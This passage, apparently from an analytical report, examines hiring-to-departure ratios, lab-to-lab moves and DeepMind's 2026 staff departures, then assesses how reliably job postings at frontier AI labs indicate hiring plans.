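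## Hiring, departures and moves between labs

Retention rates lag because they track people hired years ago. Comparing a lab's hires with its departures gives a more current picture. The latest such comparison seems to be Zeki Data's from August 2026, which covers only researchers and advanced engineers. Google did not respond to Nolan's request for comment on the results.

| | Arrivals per departure | Period | Yearly growth in technical staff since 2022 |
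|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 12 | second quarter of 2023 | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 | third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | not given |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% |
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% |

All four labs, including DeepMind, were still hiring more people than they lost. The table isn't quite a fair ranking, because DeepMind's latest figure covers part of one recent quarter, while the others cover all of 2025. If hiring slowed everywhere in 2026, the other three labs' ratios have fallen too.

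### From ratios to exit rates

A lab's ratio depends on how fast it is growing as well as on how many people leave:

ratio = 1 + g/e

where g is net growth and e is the exit rate, both as shares of average headcount.

Anyone who knows a lab's ratio and its growth can turn this formula around to estimate its exit rate:

e = g / (ratio − 1)

Zeki's growth rates compare the end of a year with its start, so they need converting to g, which is the year's growth divided by average staff. At 152% a year, Anthropic would go from 100 technical staff to 252, averaging 176, so g is 152/176, or 86%. Dividing that by 21 gives an exit rate of about 4%. At 97% a year, OpenAI would go from 100 to 197, so g is 65%, and dividing by 4.7 gives an exit rate of about 14%.

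These estimates are rough, mostly because the growth rates are averages since 2022 while the ratios are for 2025 alone. OpenAI's exit rate would be about 9% if its technical staff grew by 50% in 2025, and about 18% if it grew by 150%. For Anthropic, any growth between 100% and 250% gives an exit rate between 3% and 5%, because the formula divides growth by such a large number. So Anthropic's technical staff probably left at a much lower rate than OpenAI's in 2025, provided that Zeki was about equally good at spotting departures from both.

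SignalFire's older retention figures implied higher exit rates, about 11% a year at Anthropic and 18% at OpenAI. Uncertainty about growth could explain the difference between the two sources for OpenAI, but not for Anthropic. With 11% of staff leaving and growth of 86%, Anthropic's ratio would have been about 9. Zeki would have had to miss about three in five of the people who left to arrive at 22. Late profile updates hide some departures, but probably not that many.

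A better explanation may be that so many of Anthropic's staff were new. SignalFire followed people through two full years, whereas many of the people in Zeki's count for 2025 had been at Anthropic for only a few months and had had little time to leave. If that is the reason, Anthropic's exit rate will probably rise as these people stay longer, even if the company remains just as good a place to work.

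### DeepMind's fall from 12 to 2

The same formula gives a rough idea of how much of DeepMind's fall could be due to slower growth.

If a steady 10% of DeepMind's technical staff left each year, a ratio of 12 would mean that the lab was growing in the spring of 2023 at a yearly pace of 110% of its average headcount. A lab that kept this up for a year would go from 450 people to 1,550. At the 27% a year that Zeki measured, DeepMind would need more than five years to grow that much. Slower growth therefore can't be the whole explanation unless the spring of 2023 was a very unusual quarter.

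Zeki's figures imply that DeepMind grew at a pace that would take a lab from 1,000 people to about 1,320 in three months. Few labs could hire that fast, but DeepMind had merged with Google Brain. If Zeki counted relabelled Brain staff as arrivals, one of them for every three people already at DeepMind would have been enough to produce that growth.

If DeepMind had grown at a steady 27% a year, its exit rate would have risen from about 2% in 2023 to about 24% in 2026. Such a rise would be very bad for the lab, but these numbers are hard to believe. SignalFire's retention figure for DeepMind implied that about 12% of the lab's hires left each year, so 2% would have been remarkably low, especially during a merger.

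The truth is probably a mixture. The merger may well have inflated the first figure, DeepMind's growth has probably slowed, and some more people may be leaving. When the ratio is 2, the exit rate equals the growth rate. If DeepMind's technical staff are now growing by 12% a year, then 12% a year are leaving, which matches the rate from SignalFire's older figure. Zeki's ratio is therefore compatible with no increase in departures. Quarterly headcounts would settle this by letting anyone calculate the exit rate directly.

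Google has also kept moving teams between DeepMind and the rest of the company since the merger. Google's *The AI opportunity* announced that the team behind the Gemini app would join DeepMind, and Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* reported that its Responsible AI teams were moving there too. Any engineers among them could look like new hires. In August 2026, Google told staff that some teams were leaving DeepMind for the main company, according to The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a Reuters report. If those people now edit their profiles, the next count could show another wave of departures from DeepMind, even though none of them has left Google.

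### DeepMind's share of hires in Europe

Zeki also looked at hiring by region. In 2022–23 DeepMind accounted for 49% of research and advanced-engineering hires in the region made up of Europe, Africa and the Middle East. By 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%, and Zeki recorded no steeper decline for a major AI lab anywhere. The main gainers were Anthropic and the French lab Mistral, though Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, also named Microsoft and Meta.

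DeepMind's share could have fallen from 49% to 18.6% without the lab hiring fewer people if total hiring in the region had grown 2.6-fold. Zeki found that research and engineering hiring across the sector had grown by 23% a year since 2022, which compounds to about 1.9-fold over three years. If hiring in the region grew at that rate, the number of people DeepMind hired there would have fallen by about 30%, much less than the 62% fall in its share.

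The 23% covers all regions, and hiring in Europe may have grown faster, partly because Mistral didn't exist until 2023. When a region has one big lab and several others arrive, the first lab's share of hires will fall. That share is also weak evidence of which lab employs the most people. DeepMind built up a large staff in London years before its rivals did, and a lab that is already staffed needs fewer new hires.

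The loss of share still matters for recruitment. In 2022, researchers in Paris or London who wanted to work on frontier models had few places to apply other than DeepMind. They can now choose between half a dozen employers, so DeepMind has to compete for people who might once have joined it by default.

### The "net loss" in language models

Zeki compared the specialisms of people who left DeepMind over 12 months with those of people who joined. Among leavers, 19.2% specialised in large language models and multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text, compared with 15.6% of joiners. Nolan describes this as a net loss.

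DeepMind almost certainly gained more language-model specialists than it lost. For every 100 people who leave, 200 join. About 19 of the leavers and 31 of the joiners are language-model specialists, a net gain of about 12. DeepMind would lose specialists overall only if it hired fewer than 1.23 people for each one who left. The ratio of two joiners per leaver covers a single quarter, while the data on specialisms cover a full year. If the ratio fell to 2 over the course of that year, the gain was larger.

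The share of DeepMind's staff who specialise in language models probably fell a little. If the lab has 1,000 technical staff and the leavers are typical of them, 192 are specialists. After 100 people leave and 200 join, 204 of the 1,100 staff would be specialists, so their share would fall from 19.2% to 18.5%.

Even this small decline could be due to chance. With two joiners per leaver, a gap of 3.6 percentage points exceeds the usual 95% margin of error only if there were at least 650 leavers. To lose that many in a year, DeepMind would need to employ about a quarter of everyone Zeki tracks and lose one in eight of those employees. That's possible, but Nolan's article gives no headcount for the lab.

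A more serious worry for DeepMind is which specialists left. Zeki's percentages give Noam Shazeer, who helped lead the work on Gemini, no more weight than a research engineer in a first job, and may leave him out entirely, since Zeki excludes managers and executives. A lab that lost 19 people and gained 31 could still be weaker if the 19 were the ones who knew how to run the largest experiments. The percentages don't show whether this happened at DeepMind.

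### Moves between pairs of labs

Some counts cover only moves between two labs. In its 2025 report, SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. For DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

It is tempting to read these ratios as votes, with eight engineers preferring Anthropic for every one who prefers OpenAI. But the ratio would be lopsided even if nobody preferred either lab, because some labs have many more leavers than others and some have many more jobs to fill. A fair test starts by asking what would happen if everyone who left a lab simply went wherever there were openings. In that case,

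expected moves from A to B = departures from A × B's share of all hires

Suppose lab A loses 200 people in a year, lab B loses 50, and each lab makes a tenth of all hires in the industry. About 20 of A's leavers would join B, and about five of B's leavers would join A. The lab-to-lab ratio would be 4 to 1 in B's favour even if no one preferred B.

If the two labs don't hire equally, the expected ratio is

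(departures from A × hires by B) / (departures from B × hires by A)

This is B's arrivals-to-departures ratio divided by A's. Zeki put those ratios at 22 for Anthropic and 5.7 for OpenAI in 2025, so even with no preference between the two, moves from OpenAI to Anthropic should outnumber moves the other way by about 3.9 to 1. SignalFire's 8 to 1 is about twice that. If the two sets of figures covered the same years, this would be decent evidence that engineers preferred Anthropic, but by a factor of two rather than eight.

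For DeepMind, the answer depends almost entirely on the date. Dividing Anthropic's 22 by DeepMind's ratio gives an expected ratio of 1.8 to 1 in 2023, when DeepMind's ratio was 12, and 11 to 1 in 2026, when it was 2. SignalFire's figures seem to cover 2023 and 2024, when DeepMind's ratio was presumably still well above 2, so the preference for Anthropic in those years was probably real. The same 11 to 1 today would match what this calculation predicts from growth and departures alone.

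SignalFire itself wrote that some of the imbalance was to be expected, since Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving team, but it didn't estimate how much. For OpenAI, size alone explains some of the imbalance. OpenAI had about 770 people at the end of 2023 and Anthropic about 300, so if people at both were equally likely to leave, OpenAI would have had 2.6 times as many departures.

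SignalFire's phrase "eight times more likely" is also ambiguous. It could mean that eight times as many engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic as moved the other way, or that each OpenAI engineer was eight times as likely to move as each Anthropic engineer. The second reading already accounts for the difference in size, and with headcounts of 770 and 300 it implies that about 20 engineers moved to Anthropic for every one who moved to OpenAI. SignalFire calls the DeepMind figure a ratio, so the first reading seems more likely.

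It also doesn't give the number of moves, and an 8 to 1 ratio could come from nine people or from 900. If the true ratio was 4 to 1 and nine people moved, there was about a 44% chance that at least eight would go to Anthropic. If 90 people moved, the chance that at least 80 would go to Anthropic was about 2%. Both labs were small enough in 2023 and 2024 that the number of moves could easily have been in the dozens.

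This calculation takes Anthropic's low number of departures as given. But few people may have left Anthropic because they liked it there, and if so, the calculation removes some of the preference it is supposed to detect. The adjusted figure measures only whether people who had already decided to leave one lab chose the other more often than its hiring would predict. A lab could be an excellent employer and still score no better than 1.

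As Anthropic grows, more people will leave it, and some of them will go to OpenAI. The ratio may well fall below 8 as a result, but that would be weak evidence that Anthropic had become less appealing.

The same reasoning applies to Zeki's figures on where DeepMind's leavers went. Of those who left in the 12 months to August 2026, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI. The other 40% went elsewhere or had no new employer. Anthropic attracted 1.8 times as many of them as OpenAI, but whether that reflects a preference depends on how many technical staff each lab hired in total. If Anthropic hired 1.8 times as many as OpenAI that year, the number of jobs available explains the difference.

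Nolan groups Meta with DeepMind as a lab struggling in the market for talent, and Meta's ratio of 3 is low. Yet Meta, at 21%, attracted more of DeepMind's leavers than OpenAI did, which is a reason not to read too much into any of these numbers.

### DeepMind's departures and its research

According to Fortune (2026), DeepMind used to boast that nobody ever left. In 2026 it lost leading people from its language-model and science work. Shazeer went to OpenAI in June, although Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring in him and part of the team at the start-up Character.ai, according to Axios. Two days later John Jumper announced a move to Anthropic, and Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had also worked on AlphaFold, soon followed. On August 5 it emerged that Jeff Dean was leaving with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to start a company called Discovery Loop.

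That same afternoon Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and had run it since, gave up day-to-day control to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over and now reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

Many people inside and outside the lab link these departures to a shift in its research from open-ended science to improving and selling Gemini. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". The Business Times reported that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had spent recent months urging key AI staff to commit fully to Gemini.

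Pushmeet Kohli, a DeepMind vice president, has said on the record much the same as the former employees and anonymous sources. His account helps because former employees have their grievances and anonymous sources may have their own reasons for talking. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, Kohli told the Financial Times that for nine years the strategy had been to focus on grand challenges, each with a concrete goal, and that "the strategy has evolved". When a vice president and a disgruntled former engineer agree about a lab's direction, they are probably right, and their agreement is better evidence than any staffing figure.

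The AlphaFold team is the usual example. Zeki counted 13 leavers among the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors, which is close to what DeepMind's overall turnover would predict. SignalFire's figures imply that about 12% of DeepMind's staff leave each year, and at that rate about 14 of the 29 would have left since the paper came out in 2021. People with a famous paper get more job offers than most, so 13 might even be low.

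The Financial Times got a lower figure, finding that nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind staff who wrote the original AlphaFold papers had left the company. A quarter of 29 would be about seven people. The newspaper counted only full-time DeepMind staff and covered more than one paper, so the two counts may start from different lists. Zeki may also have counted moves to Isomorphic Labs as departures from DeepMind.

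Where DeepMind reassigned the authors who stayed is better evidence of its direction. Besides those it moved to Gemini, it sent some to enzyme design, genomics and nuclear fusion. Jumper and Adler had joined Code Strike, an internal team Google set up to improve its models' coding. Google had moved Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, from proteins to programming tools some months before he resigned, so tracking only resignations would have missed the change.

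A more innocent explanation for breaking up the team is that it had finished its work. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, the Harvard biologist Debora Marks, whose group did some of the work that AlphaFold built on, said she would have done "exactly the same". John Moult, who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold2 won in 2020, wasn't surprised, though he noted that many related problems remain unsolved. DeepMind told the magazine that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, which would place them well before the worst of the 2026 departures and make it less likely that the lab was rushing to fill gaps.

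This explains why DeepMind would end a project, but not why it sent the people where it did. A lab that still organised itself around grand challenges could have given the whole team another challenge. Some members did move to other scientific problems, such as fusion, so only part of the team went to Gemini.

DeepMind has also become more secretive. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had introduced a tougher internal review of papers and a six-month embargo on some of its strategically sensitive work on generative AI. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. Hurd noted that the decline in the lab's hiring figures coincided with the stricter rules, which may plausibly have put off academics. But Nolan's article gives DeepMind's ratio only for 2023 and 2026. Between those years came the new rules, the rise of Anthropic, the push on Gemini and a wave of large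 pay offers from Meta, and two ratios aren't enough to show which of these mattered. Quarterly ratios might be, if the fall became noticeably steeper after the rules changed.

Google disputes parts of this account. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that talent moves regularly between technology companies, and that DeepMind would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, which the company denied. One of the engineers called the change a "small step" in a longer trend. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), Google did not attribute the change of leadership to delays in releasing models, though Pichai's memo to staff said the work had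 to speed up.

Others thought the new appointment changed very little. Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, argued that Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day. If so, the August announcement was a late sign of a change inside the lab, and anyone who dated the change of direction from the departures would be off by months or years.

According to Zeki's figures on specialisms, DeepMind was gaining ground in robotics, embodied AI (systems that control a physical body) and machine learning for science, but losing ground in language models and computer vision. An observer with only these figures would conclude that DeepMind was turning away from Gemini and towards science and robots, in the same year that Brin was telling staff to do the opposite.

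The most likely reason is that every rival wants language-model specialists, so they are the hardest people to keep and to replace. DeepMind can also put more people on Gemini by reassigning scientists it already has. The gain in robotics may reflect real expansion, but the figures for language models probably reflect demand from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta at least as much as DeepMind's own.

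## Job postings

Job postings usually show what new hires will work on, which hiring and departure figures seldom do. But CareerXroads (2026), a network for corporate recruiters, calls postings "signals of intent, not confirmed outcomes" in an analysis that draws on more than 350,000 employers' careers sites.

### Collecting the listings

Labs recruit through specialised software that also publishes their vacancies online. OpenAI uses Ashby and DeepMind uses Greenhouse, so a short program can copy every title, team and city within minutes. For *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, Lindsay collected listings from both systems and from Anthropic's careers page, then used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to sort them.

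Counts of a lab's job postings depend heavily on whether the listings come from the lab itself. By early September 2026, OpenAI's own careers page showed 781 jobs, close to the 749 that FirstIn had counted on August 21. Other job boards gave very different totals. gentic.news' *AI Jobs Report 2026* (2026) showed 64 jobs at OpenAI on May 2, RocketList's *The AI Hiring Index* (2026) had 952 in July, and ResuMinder's *Careers at OpenAI* had 1,606 in mid-2026. OpenAI's hiring plans can't have changed enough in a few months to explain these differences.

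Some of the disagreement probably comes from how boards treat jobs offered in several cities. OpenAI advertises "Account Director, Startups" separately in Sydney, Munich, São Paulo and Stockholm, but has a single listing for "Account Director, Higher Education" that covers four locations. OpenAI's page counts these as five jobs, while a board that splits every listing by city would count eight. Boards may also miss listings, keep old ones or copy the same one twice. jobswithgpt, another tracker, warns users about duplicates and double counting.

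Even the listings on the official page need some cleaning. The page lists "AWS Specialist Seller" and "AWS Specialist Sellers" separately, each in two locations. Another entry, "Data Center Compute, OpenHouse Savannah 2026", looks more like a recruitment event than a job.

### Sorting jobs by function

An analyst calculates each function's share of job postings by assigning every listing to one function, such as research, sales or infrastructure, and dividing the number in each by the total. Lindsay's go-to-market category includes sales, marketing, partnerships and the engineers who help customers install the product. Every set of categories leaves some listings hard to classify, and the labs have enough of these to change the results.

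How a program classifies OpenAI's "Applied AI Engineer" jobs changes the go-to-market share of the company's openings by almost three percentage points. OpenAI's page had 22 listings with titles that began with that phrase. Sorting by title would count them as engineering jobs. But OpenAI put 21 of them in customer-facing teams, mostly one called Technical Success, so sorting by team would count those 21 as go-to-market.

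Research jobs are even harder to count separately. The same page had eight listings for work on agent post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to carry out tasks. Six had "Research" in the title, but OpenAI filed all eight under a team called Agents, so a count of the research department's vacancies could miss them all.

*The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, 2026) argues from job descriptions and company statements that the labs have largely stopped separating research from engineering. Anthropic has written that its engineers do lots of research and its researchers do lots of engineering. Piskala also quotes a new hire at Meta who said that a "research scientist" there may do either, depending on the team. If Piskala is right, the research share of a lab's job postings depends on how the lab names jobs as well as on how much research it plans to do.

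Keyword searches alone don't reliably show what a job posting is about. A study by Indeed Hiring Lab of US postings that mentioned AI between July 2024 and June 2025 found that about a quarter gave no clear idea of how the employer would use it. In food preparation, 95% of the mentions were about AI tools for recruiting workers. A word like "robotics" in a lab's posting could be just as incidental to the job, so someone has to read the description.

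### Epoch AI's count of March 2026

In their study for Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson looked at the job descriptions. They collected the listings in early March 2026 and compared the shares with those of a year earlier.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Go-to-market, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI (part of go-to-market), a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
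| Helping customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Go-to-market had become the largest category of job postings at both labs. Denain and Hutcheson emphasise the growth in technical jobs that help customers adopt AI, but these clearly grew faster than other go-to-market jobs only at Anthropic. Their share there more than doubled, while the share of other go-to-market jobs rose from 12% to 20%. At OpenAI, both groups grew by about 55%.

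When a lab advertises jobs helping customers adopt its products, some see a sign that those customers are struggling to use the products fully. They may be right, but a lab with twice as many business customers needs about twice as many people to help them, even if each customer struggles no more than before.

Just over half of the sales jobs were in the United States, 52% at Anthropic and 55% at OpenAI. Anthropic had 29% in Europe and 19% in the Asia-Pacific region, while OpenAI had 21% and 24%. Denain and Hutcheson conclude that the United States was still the main market for both. It probably was, but openings show where a lab is adding salespeople. A lab with a full team in New York and an empty office in Tokyo would advertise mostly in Tokyo.

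In March, neither lab was advertising sales jobs in Latin America or the Middle East. By early September, OpenAI was advertising at least five customer-facing jobs in São Paulo and one in Abu Dhabi. The gaps in March were therefore a poor guide to where OpenAI would be hiring six months later.

Denain and Hutcheson also looked for signs of new products in the job postings. OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device, and the descriptions mentioned a battery, a camera, a custom chip and AI models that run on the device. Two hardware and operations jobs in Singapore suggested OpenAI was preparing to manufacture something. OpenAI also had seven openings in robotics. DeepMind had nine robotics openings, which suggested it was working on a humanoid robot with dexterous hands, and two openings for smart glasses.

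The postings also showed how the labs were securing computing power and data. OpenAI had 21 openings for work on its own chips, about 3% of its listings. Anthropic had no chip openings, but it was seeking engineers to oversee data centres that other companies would design and build, and three lawyers to negotiate the contracts. xAI had 27 openings in data labelling. The other three labs advertised none, probably because they outsource the work or recruit for it less visibly.

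The number of job listings is a poor guide to how much a company is spending on computing. A company that rents its data centres can commit billions of dollars with a few lawyers and engineers, whereas one that designs its own chips has to hire a whole team before it has any chips to use. Anthropic's three legal openings could easily represent more spending on computing than OpenAI's 21 chip openings.

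### The 708-role count and a later one

Lindsay's post is undated but was probably written around New Year 2026. Lindsay did the count in some free time "over the holiday" and describes DeepMind's 2025 robotics releases in the past tense. The total of 708 jobs at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI together also fits that date, since OpenAI alone had about that many by March.

*What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), an anonymous web page, sorted 3,156 job openings at 25 companies in May.

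| | Lindsay, about New Year 2026 | Denain and Hutcheson, March 2026 | *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market at Anthropic | about 40% | 31% | about 30% |
| Go-to-market at OpenAI | about 40% | 28% | 29% |
| Research at OpenAI | 7 listings | 7%, or about 49 listings | not given |
| Hardware at OpenAI | none | 43 listings for chips, robots and the device | 60 listings |
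| Research at DeepMind | 36% | not given | 39%, including safety |

The three counts don't work as a time series. Read that way, they would imply that both labs cut back sharply on sales hiring early in 2026 and that OpenAI started a hardware division from nothing in about two months, and neither is likely. Lindsay's go-to-market category includes marketing and partnerships, so it may be broader than Epoch AI's. The March and May figures agree closely, which is some reassurance that roughly 30% is right for sales, although the May count is anonymous.

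Lindsay's figure of zero hardware jobs at OpenAI is almost certainly a mistake. In the same post, Lindsay predicts a consumer device partly because OpenAI was hiring camera and connectivity engineers. On OpenAI's page, such jobs have titles like "Camera Software Engineer, Consumer Devices" and belong to a team called Software, so an automatic sorter could easily have misclassified them. Such an error wouldn't explain the missing chip engineers. If OpenAI made up half of the 708 listings, either its openings doubled by March or the program missed many of them.

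### Share and number

A function's share of a lab's openings can fall while the lab is trying to hire more people for it. Suppose a lab has 200 openings, 40 of them in research, and a year later has 700 openings, 84 of them in research. Research has fallen from 20% of openings to 12%, but the number of research openings has more than doubled.

The number of research openings rises if total openings grow by a factor greater than the old research share divided by the new one. If the share falls from 20% to 12%, that factor is 20/12, so total openings must grow by more than 67%.

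The same test applies to Epoch AI's figures. Jobs outside go-to-market fell from 83% to 69% of Anthropic's openings, but their number still rose if total openings grew by more than 20%, which they almost certainly did given how fast the company was growing. The shift towards sales is therefore not evidence that Anthropic was advertising fewer other jobs. Denain and Hutcheson give research's share of openings only for 2026, so we can't tell whether it fell.

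Shares can also mislead in the opposite direction. SignalFire found in its 2026 report that software engineers made up 55% of hires at 12 large technology companies, up from 46% in 2019. The companies hired 11% fewer engineers, but engineering's share rose because total hiring fell by 25%.

### How long listings stay open

Some jobs take longer to fill than others, and slow ones take up more of a careers page. If a lab posts jobs at a steady rate,

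open roles = jobs posted per day × average days open

Suppose a lab posts one sales job and one research job every day. If sales jobs stay open for 90 days and research jobs for 30, its careers page will eventually show 90 sales openings and 30 research openings. A visitor would think the lab wanted three salespeople for every researcher, when it is looking for equal numbers.

Hireology's *November 2025 Hiring Pulse* (2025) provides a real example, although from ordinary businesses that use its recruitment software. These businesses opened 14,594 postings in October and 11,542 in November, a fall of 21%. The average number open on any day stayed at about 17,300, so a count of open jobs would not have shown the drop in new ones. The formula, which is only approximate when conditions are changing, gives an average posting duration of about 37 days in October and 45 in November.

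Slower hiring could therefore produce some of the rise in sales jobs' share of openings at the labs. For it to explain the whole rise at Anthropic, from 17% to 31%, sales jobs would have to stay open 2.2 times as long as before, relative to other jobs. At OpenAI, they would have to stay open 1.8 times as long. Both changes are implausibly large, but if Anthropic's sales jobs stayed open just 30% longer, their share would rise from 17% to 21% without any change in what the lab was posting.

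Very old listings have an outsized effect on the average count. OpenAI's 3.2-year-old advertisement for a safety-training researcher contributes as much to it as 38 jobs that each stay open for a month. Standing advertisements like this help a lab that would hire a brilliant researcher at any time, but they don't show what the lab is planning this quarter.

To correct for this, analysts need to know when each listing appeared and when it came down. They can find out by saving the careers page every day, but dates from job boards are less reliable. In June, refresh.cv's *OpenAI open jobs* gave the date January 27, 2026 for at least seven jobs, ranging from privacy engineering to work on accelerator chips, which could well be the day the site collected them. At least one of these listings was not out of date, because OpenAI's own page still showed a backend engineering job in its "GTM Innovation"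 team around September.

### Listings with no planned hire

Some employers advertise "ghost jobs", which they don't intend to fill. US senator Gallego (2026) asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics in June how it checks whether the openings in its monthly survey are genuine. Under the survey's definition, an employer has an opening only if it has work for a particular position, is looking outside the company for someone to fill it, and could have that person start within 30 days. A lab's standing advertisement for talented researchers might not meet that definition, even though it appears as an opening on the careers page.

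Estimates of how common ghost jobs are vary mainly because they measure different things. Fortune (2026) cited a 2024 survey in which 40% of employers admitted to advertising at least one job they didn't mean to fill. That is a share of employers, so a company with one ghost job among a thousand real ones would be included.

Shibu (2025), in *‘Ghost Job’ Postings Could Be the Reason You’re Not Getting Hired*, reported that nearly one in three US postings go nowhere. MyPerfectResume, a company that helps people write résumés, calculated the figure from the official survey of openings and hires. But the survey counts openings on a single day and hires over a whole month, so the two aren't comparable. An employer that advertises 100 jobs a month and fills each one after 45 days has 150 jobs open on any given day and makes 100 hires a month. Subtracting hires from openings would suggest that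 a third of its jobs were fake, though it filled them all.

Clarify Capital's *Ghost Jobs Are Haunting the U.S. Job Market* (2026) collected 176,268 listings from the job site Indeed in February and flagged any that had been up for 30 days or more as a potential ghost job. This test also flags real jobs that are slow to fill. If every listing led to a hire after exactly 90 days, two-thirds of those open at any moment would be flagged. Clarify Capital lends to small businesses, and the study is partly marketing.

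*Why is it so hard to find a job now?* (Ng, 2024), the most careful attempt to measure ghost jobs, estimates that they may make up as much as 21% of job advertisements. Ng defines ghost jobs as openings without an immediate or reasonably foreseeable vacancy, which excludes real jobs that take a long time to fill. Ng gathered 269,347 English-language reviews by job seekers of interviews at about 1,200 companies and had ChatGPT classify some of them. Ng then used these classifications to train a smaller language model to classify the rest.

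However, Ng's data are interview reviews, so the 21% isn't directly a share of advertisements. A ghost job that never leads to an interview gets no review, which would make the estimate too low. On the other hand, careless recruiters can look like dishonest ones. Ng treats one review as suspicious because the candidate waited three months for a call and was asked nothing about competence, but the company may just have been bad at hiring.

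Greenhouse, whose software DeepMind uses, reported in 2025 that between 18% and 22% of postings each quarter are never filled, according to JobMentis' *Ghost jobs* (2026). This is close to Ng's figure, but a real job may also go unfilled because the budget disappeared or nobody suitable applied. One recruitment specialist told SHRM, the professional association for human resources staff, that outdated listings were probably one of the main causes of ghost jobs, since many stay up until somebody remembers to delete them. This should be less of a problem on a lab's own careers page than on a job board that copies it.

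None of these studies measured frontier labs. Inactive listings inflate the number of openings, and they also distort each function's share if they are more common in some functions than in others. Ng found more of them in specialised industries, where companies keep advertising to have candidates ready, and AI research is highly specialised. If 30% of the research listings in the earlier example were inactive, compared with 10% of the others, research would make up 9.6% of the genuine openings instead of 12%.

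### Several hires from one listing, and hires without one

Research could make up a much larger share of hires than of job openings. A lab can hire a group of research engineers through one general listing, whereas a listing for an "Account Director, Insurance" in New York probably leads to one hire. If each of the 84 research listings produced three hires and each of the other 616 produced one, research would account for 29% of new staff.

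Revelio Labs' *Ghost Jobs* (2023) compared postings with hires across the United States. It matched each posting to jobs that started within six months at the same company, in the same state, and with the same role and seniority. Hires per posting fell from 0.75 in 2018 to below 0.5 in 2023. Revelio concluded that fewer than half of postings lead to a hire, but an average can't show that. If ten postings in every hundred led to five hires each and the other 90 led to none, the ratio would also be 0.5.

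BambooHR's *More Applicants, Fewer Hires* (2026) shows how different the ratio can be in another data set. BambooHR, which sells human resources software, recorded 1.05 million hires in 2025 and at most about 16,800 postings a month. That is more than five hires per posting, presumably because many of its customers use the software to keep records but advertise elsewhere. The trend is more useful than the ratio. Postings held steady from 2022 to 2025 while hires fell by more than 20%, so steady postings don't guarantee steady hiring.

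The percentages in the May count imply that Anthropic had about 430 openings. If the company grew at a steady percentage rate between the two headcounts in its stock-market filing, it was adding about 300 people a month by May. The average job would then have been open for about six weeks if each listing led to one hire, or twelve weeks if each led to two. Both are believable, so the totals alone don't show how many people a typical listing brings in.

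Lindsay notes that job postings miss internal transfers, acquisitions made to get a team, and jobs that labs fill through private contacts. These routes probably matter most for senior researchers. Noam Shazeer, for example, probably did not find his job at OpenAI on its careers page. DeepMind changed the direction of its research by reassigning the AlphaFold scientists, without needing to post any jobs.

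Labs know that rivals, journalists and investors read their careers pages, and can word their job postings accordingly. Gallego lists signalling growth to investors as one reason companies post jobs they don't plan to fill, and a lab preparing to sell shares has the same incentive. A lab may also want to keep some projects secret. OpenAI's "Special Situations" team has an uninformative name, but one of its vacancies, for a deal lead, has "Semiconductors" in brackets after the title.

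### Openings and existing staff

Job openings show which roles a lab is adding, and these may be very different from the roles it already has. At the six labs in SignalFire's 2026 report, 2.3% of staff worked in legal departments. The shares of staff in legal, recruiting and finance were all higher than at large technology companies, while the shares in sales, marketing and design were similar. SignalFire attributes the large back offices to the complexity of financing computing power, paying staff in stock and dealing with lawsuits and regulation.

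In the May count, finance and corporate development made up 10% of Anthropic's openings, about twice finance's 5.1% share of staff across the six labs SignalFire covered. The comparison is loose because the categories and companies differ, but a gap like this is expected when a company is building up a department, as Anthropic would have been in the months before its stock-market listing.

A lab's staff mix changes slowly, even when a large share of its openings are for one type of job. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 15% of them in go-to-market jobs, and hires 500 more, 31% of them for go-to-market. The go-to-market share of all staff rises to only about 20%.

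Anthropic's study of its own workforce gives a better idea of whom it hired than its job postings do. If the company at least tripled in size while technical staff fell from 61% of employees to 56%, between 53% and 56% of its net new staff were technical. The shares of openings in research (12%) and go-to-market (31%) could, on their own, give the mistaken impression that Anthropic was becoming a sales company. Much of its technical hiring was presumably in engineering, and as Piskala points out, Anthropic's engineers also do research. *The Evolving AI Workforce* (2025) found a shift towards non-technical jobs across 19 AI companies between 2023 and 2025, so the postings probably show the right direction of change even if they exaggerate its size.

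### When a posting is good evidence

Postings are most informative when a lab starts something new that requires unusual skills. In September, OpenAI was advertising for an "Actuator Gear Design Engineer", who would design gears for the motors that move a robot's joints. A company that isn't building robots has almost no reason to hire such an engineer. Suppose that in a given year half of the labs building robots would advertise this kind of job, but only one in 200 other labs would. The likelihood ratio is then 100, so an observer who had put the chance of a robot programme at 10% should raise it to about 92% after seeing one listing.

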